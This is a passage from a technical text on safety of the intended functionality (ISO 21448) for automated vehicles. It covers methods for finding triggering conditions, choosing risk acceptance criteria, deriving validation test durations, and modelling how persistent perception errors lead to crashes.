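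In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a Level 4 vehicle, which needs no driver within its ODD, and added a fifth step to identify triggering conditions. They analysed one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two hazardous behaviours: failing to stop for a pedestrian in the lane, and steering out of the lane towards a nearby pedestrian.

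The guide words produced 14 unsafe control actions. Graubohm and colleagues set aside two that involved errors by a remote human operator and expanded the other 12 into 103 loss scenarios. Only 55 of these were relevant to SOTIF, since most of the rest described failures of control units or communication networks, which come under ISO 26262. The researchers linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions. In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a person because its perception system supplies wrong information. The triggering condition is low sun, and the insufficiency is a sensor that handles glare poorly.

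The count of 18 reflects how finely Graubohm and colleagues divided the conditions. They used a few broad ones, such as rainfall and a wet road, to see whether the method worked, whereas ISO 21448 distinguishes sleet, hail, fog and several other kinds of weather. The links between conditions and scenarios are more informative than the count. Some conditions could explain more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions, so a developer who fixes one cause of a late reaction may leave 13 others.

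STPA relies on the team to identify hazards first. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if the team forgets a hazardous behaviour, the analysis will also miss every control action, scenario and condition that would have followed from it. The two hazardous behaviours they analyse do not obviously cover a car that has stopped at a crossing and pulls away while someone is still in front of it. They reject an earlier criticism that STPA amounts to haphazard brainstorming, because each question in it follows from a specific command and hazard, but they agree that its instructions for writing loss scenarios are too vague to lead reliably to triggering conditions.

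Becker and colleagues analysed a whole driving function for NHTSA, a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur" that keeps its lane and changes lanes. They used HAZOP and STPA to identify four hazards, listed the known limits of the sensors and algorithms, and then repeated STPA with 210 scenario variables, many of them from the US database of fatal crashes. This produced 59 potential triggering events from system limitations and 22 from foreseeable misuse, along with 126 possible countermeasures. The crash data were useful for the behaviour of other drivers. In one entry, the car follows a swerving vehicle ahead because the lane markings are unclear.

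The study involved no simulation or testing, so all 81 entries are at most potential triggering conditions under the 2022 standard. Several are not conditions by that standard. For example, "The lane model algorithm may incorrectly determine the edges of features" describes a wrong output but not its cause.

The entries are also broad. Becker and colleagues divide one of them, on lane markings that are hard to see, into raised reflective markers, non-traditional markings, a change from asphalt to concrete and short markings in roadworks, and they leave the list open. The 2019 text gives no clear guidance on how finely to divide an entry, and Becker and colleagues describe the detailed events as coming from "nearly infinite possibilities". The lengths of two teams' lists are therefore little help in judging which team searched better.

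### A statistical search through recorded scenes

Guide words can only prompt people to think of conditions they are already partly aware of. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) uses recorded data to show experts where their list is incomplete. The method's main tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, which is unrelated to the detector's neural network. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The method has six steps.

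1. Experts draw the diagram. In the case study, weather affects the road surface and the illumination, and these affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something hides part of the vehicle) and truncation (part of the vehicle lies outside the sensor's view) affect whether the detector misses a vehicle.
2. A program fills in the tables by counting cases in 80% of the data. If the detector missed 20 of 1,000 fully visible vehicles with no reflections, the table gives such a miss a probability of 0.02.
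3. For each vehicle in the other 20%, the program looks up the probability of what actually happened and works out a p-value, which is roughly the share of training cases that were at least as improbable. If *L* of *M* training cases had a lower probability and *E* had the same one, the p-value lies between *L*/(*M* + 1) and (*L* + *E* + 1)/(*M* + 1).
4. The program flags a scene if more than 5% of its vehicles have p-values below 5%. In a scene with fewer than 20 vehicles, one such surprise is enough.
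5. Experts look at the flagged scenes and either suggest a new triggering condition or put the surprise down to chance.
6. They add the new condition to the diagram, refill the tables and run the test again. If the program now flags fewer scenes, the data support the addition, and the experts decide whether to accept it.

The data came from a car that drove mostly on European motorways, with four lidar sensors on its roof and a neural network that detected other vehicles. The paper gives the dataset's size as about 20,000 instances but elsewhere lists 199,645 motorway points and 863 urban ones.

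On average, the program flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine by hand. In the test for missed vehicles, the experts examined 62 scenes and saw a possible new condition in 33 of them. Of the ten candidates they named, traffic density and vehicle dimensions were the most common, at 20 scenes each, and cars loaded on a trailer were among the rarer ones. One candidate, errors in the labels, was a fault in the data, not a triggering condition. Adee and colleagues retested three candidates for which they had labels, and also tried removing truncation from the diagram.

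| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed vehicles | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban setting affects missed vehicles | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped, moving) affects missed vehicles | +29.02% | Rejected |
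| Truncation no longer affects missed vehicles | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The result for traffic density is believable, since vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. But a fall in flagged scenes shows only that the diagram predicts the data better. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third variable, missing from the diagram, might cause the effect. The urban result is inconclusive because there were so few urban points.

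The method also looks for surprising results, which are not always the dangerous ones. If a detector missed half of all heavily occluded vehicles, the table would record a probability of 0.5 and no single miss would count as surprising. Because the program splits the data at random, the test scenes come from the same drives as the training scenes, so a condition that was absent from those drives, such as a low sun, cannot appear in either set.

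### Automated search

A simulator can create the scenes that the recordings lack. A search program chooses the settings for each run based on earlier results rather than at random. It measures how close each run came to failure, for example by the pedestrian's detection score, and adjusts the next run to bring it closer to failure. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as the sun drops from 20° to 10°, the program tries 5° next. This finds failures quickly, but it can return hundreds of variants of the same one.

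Newer tools automate the choice of scenes as well. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to generate scene layouts for a simulator built in Unity, a game engine. If a layout causes the navigation software to violate its safety boundaries, the framework flags an Area 3 scenario and stores the layout with the measurements as evidence. The layouts describe where objects stand, so they suit conditions such as clutter, occlusion and narrow passages. They would help much less in finding glare, which depends on how the scene looks to a camera. Someone still has to establish which part of a flagged layout caused the violation.

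*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) organises the search by combining the layers of the ODD with 21 driving behaviours. Each behaviour has a profile of the conditions that stress it most, which a team could use to decide where to look first. Wan's tool generates triggering conditions automatically from an ontology, a formal map of how scenarios, insufficiencies and dangerous manoeuvres are related.

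Another approach is to search labelled images for subgroups on which the detector performs poorly. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of 50,000 images. A program groups the images by their labels, or by similarities in the detector's internal calculations, and finds a group of 400 in which the detector misses 8%, or 32 pedestrians where 4 would be typical. The team might then use a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, to find that most of the 32 are standing in front of sunlit walls. The team should confirm the finding on new images, because a program that tests 10,000 groups at a significance level of one in a thousand would flag about ten by chance even if the detector had no weak subgroups.

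Language models have made it easy to propose triggering conditions, so testing the proposals is now the bottleneck. A team choosing between tools should compare how many confirmed, distinct conditions each one finds per hundred proposals or per thousand simulated runs. The number of failures is a poor substitute because one weakness can cause nearly all of them.

### Combinations, nameless features and simulated failures

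A detector may cope with low sun and a grey coat separately but miss a pedestrian when the two occur together. Adee's thesis lists combinations of known conditions as one source of unknown scenarios, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten seconds per simulated run, one simulator would take about 121 days to try each once, and an eleventh four-level factor would raise that to about 485 days.

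Developers can save most of this effort by covering only pairs of factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, making 720 pairings. Every run covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all. However, these runs can miss failures that need three conditions at once, because any three factors have 64 combinations of levels and 30 runs can include at most 30 of them. The low-sun miss depends on the sun's height, the direction of the street and the coat, so a pairwise plan could easily overlook it. A sensible compromise is to test all pairs, then add triples where the engineers see a physical reason for an interaction, as between glare and low contrast. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) also lists methods that sample the interactions between features.

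All of this assumes that someone can name the factors. A learned detector responds to patterns of pixels, and some of its weaknesses may not match anything on a list of weather and road types. For example, it might fail on people in front of railings with a certain spacing, or on an artefact of image compression. In the lidar study, the experts could not suggest a condition for 29 of the 62 flagged scenes. Some of those scenes were probably flagged by chance, but Adee and colleagues say the scenes may contain conditions the experts missed.

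When developers cannot describe a weakness, they can still keep the images that expose it as a test set, collect similar ones for training and check whether the next version does better. But they cannot easily restrict the ODD to avoid it, because a restriction needs a condition that the car or its operator can recognise.

Simulation can produce triggering conditions that exist only in the simulator. For example, a detector trained on real photographs may miss a rendered pedestrian because its edges are unnaturally sharp or its skin looks flat. A simulator can also hide a real condition, for instance if its camera model leaves out the lens flare caused by a low sun. A team should therefore reproduce each simulated failure on a test track or find matching cases in road recordings. Until then, the condition stays on the list as a potential triggering condition, and one failed attempt to reproduce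 it on a track is weak grounds for deleting it.

### When to stop searching

None of these methods proves that a list of triggering conditions is complete. Graubohm and colleagues leave open whether anyone can adequately check how thorough an STPA is. Adee and colleagues say that their diagram might remain incomplete even after many rounds. In the 2019 text of ISO 21448, analysis of known conditions aims to cover every condition on the list, while the search for unknown conditions aims for statistical confidence that they do not pose an unreasonable risk. That confidence requires evidence from driving as well as analysis.

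A team can still have good reasons to stop the analysis, the strongest being that several different methods have stopped finding anything new. If an STPA, a simulator search and a month of road recordings all return variants of existing entries, another week of the same work will probably add little. A falling rate of discovery from one method is much weaker evidence, because that method may only have exhausted what it can find. For example, a simulator that doesn't model lens flare will soon stop finding new glare conditions.

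It also helps to record an answer for every pairing of a capability limit with a scenario factor, even if the answer is "no plausible effect, because…". An assessor can then challenge individual answers, including the reasons for ruling a condition out, which a list of only the remaining conditions would omit. People who did not build the detector should try to add to the list before it is final, since the builders are likely to share the assumptions that went into the training data.

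The decision to stop searching applies to one version of the system in one ODD. After each retraining, the team must repeat at least the tests of known conditions. A new camera changes the list of capability limits, and a move to a city further north brings longer hours of low sun and perhaps snow.

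## Setting a risk limit and turning it into a test target

After confirming a triggering condition, developers still have to decide whether the car is safe enough to release. Even if they knew that it failed to slow for a pedestrian once in every 50,000 hours, they would need a limit to compare that rate with. This limit is the acceptance criterion. It has to rule out unreasonable risk, which ISO defines as risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can estimate the size of a risk, but under this definition the limit depends on a moral judgment.

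### Four principles for choosing a limit

ISO 21448 offers four principles on which developers can base a risk limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence that each principle needs.

| Principle | What it demands | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") | The new system's total risk is not significantly higher than that of comparable existing systems | Acceptance criteria of those systems |
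| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes, compared with human driving | Analysis of the risk reduction it achieves |
| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Developers keep reducing the risk until further reduction would take an unreasonable sacrifice | Feasibility of further measures |
| MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) | The system adds very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die | Mortality statistics for the target market |

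GAMAB lets developers trade one hazard against another. Under the 2019 text, a new camera that missed more pedestrians in low sun would be acceptable if it missed sufficiently fewer at night. The principle is hard to apply to a product with no comparable predecessor.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a positive risk balance as a lower risk of injury and death than in a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which sets out the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, applies this comparison separately to each level of injury. Its illustrative figures assume 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The framework also requires the system's rate to be lower than the human rate by a safety factor.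 With a factor of 1.5, the limit would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one severe or fatal injury in 10 million hours. The human figures have to come from the same kind of driving. Restricting a car to motorway traffic jams may make it safer, but it can also tighten the limit, because human drivers may injure fewer people there.

European regulations limit which human drivers can serve as the benchmark. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 cars, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, for Level 4, both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This excludes the drunk, tired and speeding drivers whom ordinary accident statistics include. If such drivers accounted for a third of the 150 injuries and deaths above, but few of the hours driven, the benchmark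 would fall to about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The same safety factor would then lower the limit to about 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

ALARP sets no numerical risk limit in advance. Suppose that 100,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year and cause 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, or four a year in total. A second camera would halve that and cost €100 per car. Over ten years it would prevent 20 injuries for €10 million, or €500,000 each, and the developers would have to fit it unless they could show that this cost was unreasonable. The 2019 ISO text recommends ALARP for new technologies without established good practice. Its weakness is that the acceptable risk depends on the price of safety measures such as the camera.

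MEM is used in railway safety. Engineers traditionally put the lowest death rate, that of children aged about 5 to 15, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and allow one technical system to add at most 10⁻⁵ a year to anyone's risk of death. For someone who rides in a car for 400 hours a year, that limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The rate for human drivers in the BMW example is 10⁻⁸ per hour, so with one person in each car, an automated car could satisfy MEM while being two and a half times as deadly as the drivers it replaced. The choice of principle can therefore matter more than any later refinement of the calculation.

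### What ISO 21448 requires

Developers do not have to use any of these principles. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) examined ISO 21448's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and validation strategy and found that none requires developers to quantify risk. A qualitative criterion is enough. In one of the standard's examples, developers compare an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with.

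As in the example of hands-off driving, the initial risk evaluation leaves out exposure. It also reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions about whether the behaviour could cause any harm, from a bruise to a death, and whether people could fail to control it. If both answers are yes, the developers must set an acceptance criterion. If either is no, they must document why.

Putze and colleagues consider this a step back from ISO 26262 and say that ISO gives no reason for it. They also find the two zero ratings inconsistent. Controllability is zero if a hazard is "controllable in general", which allows an occasional injury, but severity is zero only if there is "no resulting harm". Since a hazard is by definition a potential source of harm, strictly speaking no hazard could have a severity of zero.

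The yes-or-no questions are a defensible way to decide what to analyse further, because they keep rare but harmful behaviour under consideration. They do not help a team divide its testing between a likely bruise and an unlikely death. The team needs exposure and graded severity again to do that, and ISO suggests using them later, when planning validation.

Teams also have less freedom to avoid numbers than it seems, because all four named principles lead naturally to quantitative limits. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a maximum crash rate for each severity class, which developers might express as the average distance between crashes. Putze and colleagues point out that once a team has adopted such a limit, it has to quantify the residual risk to compare it with the limit.

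Meeting an average limit is not enough, because ISO 21448 also requires that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A car that stayed below 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour overall but failed to detect most wheelchair users would not meet this requirement. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly proposes separate "global" and "scenario-based" acceptance criteria.

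### From a limit on injuries to a limit on behaviour

Serious injuries are so rare that a test fleet can hardly measure their rate. In Annex C.2 of the 2022 standard, ISO therefore shows how to convert a limit on harm into a limit on the hazardous behaviour that precedes it, which is more frequent:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

The vertical bar means "given". In the running example, the hazardous behaviour is failing to slow for a pedestrian at the kerb or in the road. All the values are invented.

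- A_H is the highest acceptable rate of the harm: 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour.
- R_HB is the highest acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour, which the developers want to find.
- P(E|HB) is the probability of exposure, meaning that when the car fails to slow, the pedestrian is on a collision course with it: 0.05.
- P(C|E) is the probability that nobody then prevents the collision: 0.5. The C stands for controllability, although the term measures how often control fails.
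- P(S|C) is the probability that the collision causes a serious injury: 0.2.

The three probabilities multiply to 0.005, so one failure to slow in 200 seriously injures someone. The limit on the behaviour can therefore be 200 times as high as the limit on injuries:

R_HB = 10⁻⁷ / 0.005 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is one failure to slow in 50,000 hours. A car that fails exactly this often is on the borderline.

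### How long the car must drive

The developers now need a validation target, such as a number of hours that the car must drive without the hazardous behaviour. Suppose that the behaviour occurs at random with a constant average rate *R*, and that one occurrence does not make another more likely. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) describes the Poisson distribution as one of the most common models for such events, though road testing may not satisfy its assumptions. It gives the probability of exactly *k* events in τ hours as

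P(*k*) = e^(−*R*τ) (*R*τ)^*k* / *k*!

For *k* = 0 this is simply e^(−*R*τ). A car exactly at the limit would have a probability of e^(−R_HB τ) of completing the test without an event, and a worse car would have a smaller one. To be able to claim a confidence of α, the developers make the test long enough that the probability of such a lucky pass is only 1 − α:

e^(−R_HB τ) = 1 − α, and therefore τ = −ln(1 − α) / R_HB

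At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car must drive about three times the average interval that the limit allows between events. In the running example that is about 150,000 hours, which 100 test cars driving ten hours a day would complete in 150 days. Testing the injury limit directly would take about 30 million hours without a serious injury, or 82 years with the same fleet.

A supervising driver makes the task much easier. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a lane-keeping system that can steer only gently, so that drivers can correct most of its mistakes. The framework suggests that one failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and the same rule would then require only 3,000 hours of testing.

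Copying the rule from the literature can introduce two errors. In its 2019 text, ISO mistakenly writes that a successful test shows an incident rate "greater than or equal to" the target, when an event-free run supports the claim that the rate is less than or equal to the target. The symbol α also has different meanings in different sources. ISO uses it for the confidence, while Betschinske and colleagues use it for the probability of a lucky pass and accordingly write −ln(α) where ISO has −ln(1 − α). Putting their α of 0.05 into ISO's formula would give a test of about 2,600 hours instead of 150,000.

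The 95% means that a car whose event rate is at or above the limit would pass at most one such test in 20. It is not the probability that this particular car meets the limit. Cars that meet the limit can also fail the test. One with half the permitted rate would get through 150,000 hours without an event only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one test in four.

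Developers can reduce that danger by deciding beforehand to allow one event. The test then requires about 237,000 hours by the Poisson formula, but the car with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 92% of the time. Developers cannot make this choice after an event has occurred because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending a failed test would give bad cars more than the intended 5% chance of passing. In their scheme, the developers have to start a new test after a failure, first modifying the system if the event was serious enough.

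### The emergency braking example

Annex B of the 2019 text applies similar reasoning to rear-end collisions caused by an emergency braking system that brakes unnecessarily. ISO derives a test distance in four steps.

1. Define the hazardous behaviour. Braking counts if it lasts longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it. The system works between 5 and 80 km/h and brakes at up to 0.9 g.
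2. Simulate the car behind. Both cars start at the same speed. In each of many runs, the program draws the gap between them and the following driver's reaction time from known distributions. The result is the share of false brakings that end in a collision, for each starting speed.
3. Take the existing risk from crash statistics. The number of cars multiplied by the average distance each one travels in a year, divided by the number of rear-end collisions, gives the distance between collisions. An assurance coefficient lengthens this distance as a safety margin.
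4. Multiply the distance between collisions by the share from the simulation, then plan the test drives. In ISO's sample plan, half the data come from daytime, 35% from night and 15% from dusk.

To use invented numbers, if human drivers have one rear-end collision every 8 million kilometres and 5% of false brakings cause one, the limit allows an average of one false braking every 400,000 kilometres. That is the test distance before any safety margin. Based on a note in Annex C of the same document, driving it once without a false braking gives only 63% confidence, and 95% would take about 1.2 million kilometres. ISO suggests that cautious assumptions elsewhere in the model may make further statistical confidence unnecessary, but the developers would have to show that their own assumptions were that cautious.

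A more serious problem is that the calculation allows false braking to cause as many rear-end collisions as already happen. Suppose there are 100 such collisions a year and the system prevents 40. If false braking added 100, the total would be 160, although ISO's stated goal is for the system not to increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

The 2022 standard is stricter. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it requires that false brakings, not just the collisions they cause, be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by humans. In the same example, the limit would be 100 false brakings, which would cause five collisions and bring the total to 65 collisions. They read this as a positive risk balance and suggest a further factor for the collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent. ISO has withdrawn the 2019 text, so a team that still uses its Annex B should at least apply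 the 2022 limit.

### Objections to the formula

Putze and colleagues criticise both the formula in Annex C.2 and the definitions behind it. ISO 21448 uses the undefined term "hazardous behaviour" to define "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency", so defining hazardous behaviour by its causes or consequences would be circular. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm. A hazard would be any potential source of harm, as in the general safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, and hazardous behaviour would be behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

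This corrects the logic, but developers must still decide what to count during the test. In the running example, the team counts every failure to slow for a pedestrian at the kerb or in the road. Another team might count only failures to slow for someone on a collision course. Its exposure factor would then be 1 instead of 0.05, its limit 10⁻⁶ per hour and its test about 3 million hours long. Either definition works if the factors match it. A team that counted only collision-course cases but kept the factor of 0.05 could approve a car that injured people at 20 times the acceptable rate.

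Putze and colleagues say that a proper decomposition needs P(S|C,E,HB), the probability of a serious injury given the failed control, the exposure and the hazardous behaviour, but Annex C.2 has only P(S|C). The shorter form is harmless if C already means an uncontrolled collision that followed this behaviour, but misleading if the developers take the value from general crash statistics. In many ordinary collisions with pedestrians, the driver brakes before the impact, whereas a car that has not detected the pedestrian hits at full speed. If this difference raised the probability of a serious injury from 0.2 to 0.4, the permitted rate would halve to 10⁻⁵ per hour and the test would grow to about 300,000 hours.

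Low sun may also change more than one factor. If it coincides with the evening rush hour, the car misses more pedestrians just when more of them are crossing. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 tells developers to account for this dependence when they use exposure to argue for a lower risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns against ignoring it in its own, similar formula, and recommends either using cautious values or dividing the scenario into smaller ones.

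Annex C.2 also treats one hazardous behaviour as if it were the only cause of the harm. Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car may stay too close because it cannot detect the ice, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls. Either can lead to the same injuries, so developers have to add together the contributions of both behaviours, and Putze and colleagues propose an inequality for this.

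In the running example, the car might also steer towards a pedestrian or pull away from a crossing while someone is still in front of it. If the three behaviours share the injury limit equally and have the same factors, each may occur at only a third of the original rate, and testing each limit separately takes about 450,000 hours. If the developers count all three behaviours together, 150,000 hours are still enough, provided that none of the three occurs. That is no longer enough if one behaviour is much more harmful than the others. For example, if steering towards a pedestrian causes a serious injury one time in 50 instead of one in 200, the joint test needs about 600,000 hours to cover the worst case.

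Finally, ISO assumes in the example that the three probabilities are known from field data. Putze and colleagues reply that they depend on the system under test. An automated car that prefers motorways will meet more trucks than one that avoids them, so even the exposure to falling ice depends on the route planner. Controllability also depends on the system. The value of 0.5 might come from cars whose drivers noticed half of the dangerous situations in time. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, only the pedestrian can react, and the probability that control fails might be 0.9. The permitted rate would then fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the test would take about 270,000 hours. A new route planner or a larger ODD could change the factors even if the detector stayed the same.

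Betschinske and colleagues note that measured factors also have margins of error, which the formula leaves out. If all three factors were actually 1.5 times their estimates, the necessary test would grow from 150,000 hours to about 500,000. The test drive would not expose the mistake, because in a successful run the vehicle never fails to slow, which leaves no cases for checking how often such failures injure someone.

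## Estimating the risk from known triggering conditions

In the running example, the car may fail to slow for a pedestrian no more than 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. To check whether it stays under that limit, developers can estimate, for each triggering condition on their list, how often the car will meet it and what fraction of those times the car will fail to slow. They then multiply the two figures for each condition and add up the products. Developers can easily get the second figure badly wrong, because they usually test a detector image by image, whereas a collision happens only if the detector misses the pedestrian in a whole series of images.

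### From missed images to a missed pedestrian

Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of test images. A single miss delays detection by a twentieth of a second, in which the low-sun car travels about 70 centimetres, and ten in a row delay it by half a second. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But a detector that always found 99 of every 100 pedestrians and never found the other would have the same average miss rate, and its probability of missing a pedestrian ten times in a row would be 10⁻².

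Even partial persistence invalidates the calculation. If the first miss has a probability of 1% and each further miss follows with a probability of 90%, ten misses in a row have a probability of 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.004.

Real detectors are much closer to the persistent case, since two images taken a twentieth of a second apart show the same coat against the same sun. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call independence unrealistic for complex detectors that report many times a second. In their example, a lidar detector lost a car for three time steps, probably because of the car's distance and because black surfaces absorb laser light. Before the gap, the tracker put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, that figure falls to 11% after the third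 miss, and the tracker might drop a car that is still there. If the model instead lets an object stay undetectable for a while, with a half-life of one time step, the figure is still 87.5%. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore cause errors in the car's tracking as well as in the safety calculation.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) confirms in simulation that the length of the gaps in detection affects collisions much more than the overall detection rate does. A car following a vehicle that its perception system sometimes lost could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that on a simulated highway, losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds (eight images at 20 per second)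 led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle was detected again, the controller treated it as a new one and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The study concerns deliberate attacks on the sensor, so its figures show that a gap can lead to collisions but not how often low sun or rain would produce such a gap.

Developers should count encounters with pedestrians instead of images. A test set of 100,000 images that shows 500 different pedestrians provides closer to 500 independent observations than to 100,000.

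### Working backwards from the crash

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) offers a way to calculate which series of misses are dangerous. STEAM, the paper's error-and-failure model, adds the timing of errors to ISO 21448's account of cause and effect. Its central concept, the hazardous error pattern, specifies how many errors, of what size and over what period, are enough to cause hazardous behaviour. MoSAFE is the method for deriving these patterns, working back from the vehicle towards the sensors.

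In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle. It should brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stop after 15 seconds with 5 metres to spare. Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide the 15 seconds into 150 steps and switch the braking off during some of them. During those steps, the car speeds up as if the road were empty. When braking returns, the car brakes as hard as it needs to, up to 8 metres per second squared. The total time without braking sets an upper limit on how severe the crash can be.

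| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97–2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29–2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76–3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

These figures assume the worst possible timing. In one run, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can do the same if it comes at the wrong moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse only single interruptions, relying on a theorem that several interruptions are never worse than the worst single one of the same total length. By their equations, the shortest interruption that can cause a collision begins when the car has already slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is about 8 metres from the obstacle.

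The derivation then moves back through the system one component at a time.

1. The vehicle cannot crash if it goes without braking in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps. The hazardous behaviour pattern is therefore 19 or more.
2. The planner stops braking exactly when the tracker reports no vehicle ahead, so the dangerous pattern at the tracker's output is the same: no vehicle reported in 19 or more steps.
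3. The tracker keeps a vehicle on its list for a few steps after the detector loses it. It can cancel some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so 19 steps without a track require at least 19 missed detections.
4. The detector is a neural network, and nobody can work back through it to the images that would cause 19 misses. Engineers have to test how often the pattern occurs.

The pattern in the third step is deliberately too broad. It includes 19 scattered misses, which the tracker would bridge without affecting the braking. This makes the estimate conservative, because the broad pattern occurs at least as often as the dangerous part of it. If developers keep the pattern's rate below a limit, the rate of crashes it could cause is also below that limit.

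But this step depends on the tracker's rules. The tracker in the low-sun car discards boxes that appear in only one image. If the detector found the old man in every second image, the planner would never receive a track, so missing him in 17 of 34 images would have the same effect as missing him in all 34. A team that applied the rule "the tracker never adds misses" to such a car would set its limit far too high.

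Czarnecki and Kuwajima connect the patterns in a fault tree like the one Pai draws for the aircraft sign detector, except that its events are patterns over time instead of single failures. In their example, braking can become hazardous because the tracker loses the vehicle for too long or because the car underestimates its own speed. If the two errors are independent and rare, the probability of hazardous braking is close to the sum of their probabilities. Before adding them, the engineers have to recalculate the table above for a car whose speed estimate is slightly wrong but within tolerance, since fewer misses are enough to make its braking hazardous. If the design relies on two redundant components for safety, they must also model both failing together.

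The type of error matters as much as its size. A planner that applied only half the required braking throughout the approach would overshoot its stopping point by less than 2 metres, which is harmless with 5 metres to spare. But two seconds without braking could cause a collision.

### Checking the derivation in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the result on a real automated-driving system running in a detailed simulator. They adjusted their model to that system's reaction times and braking, which reduced the approach to 56 frames. The model predicted that 16 missed frames would be safe, including 9 that the tracker could bridge. They then deleted the detections of the stationary vehicle for varying numbers of consecutive frames, at the moment the model identified as the worst, and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, but it crashed in 17% of the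 runs with 24 and in all of them with 27.

The prediction was conservative mainly because the model assumes the car accelerates as hard as it can while it detects no obstacle, and the real software accelerated more gently. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. The researchers estimate they would have needed orders of magnitude more runs without using the model to choose the worst moment.

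They conclude that developers can limit the crash risk in this scenario by limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 frames. That gives up most of the model's safety margin based on 100 runs. Even with no collisions in those runs, the 95% upper bound on the collision probability at 23 misses is about 3%. Setting the limit at 17 misses, the first number the model did not predict to be safe, would be easier to defend.

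Czarnecki and Kuwajima also modelled other situations, including a slower vehicle merging in front and a failure to yield at a junction, but not errors in steering. Their method requires components that exchange information people can interpret, such as a list of vehicles and their distances. It does not work for driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks, because the signals between those networks have no agreed meaning, so an engineer cannot say which signals count as a missed pedestrian.

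ISO 21448 calls for developers to identify triggering conditions, which means showing that a condition causes the errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think this is often infeasible and not strictly necessary, and their disagreement with the standard affects all the calculations below. Developers could instead divide everything that affects the sensors into classes, such as type of weather and appearance of the pedestrian, and measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each class. That is enough to estimate a risk, but knowing whether the sun or the coat causes the errors would still help developers reduce it.

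### Turning the limit into a requirement for the detector

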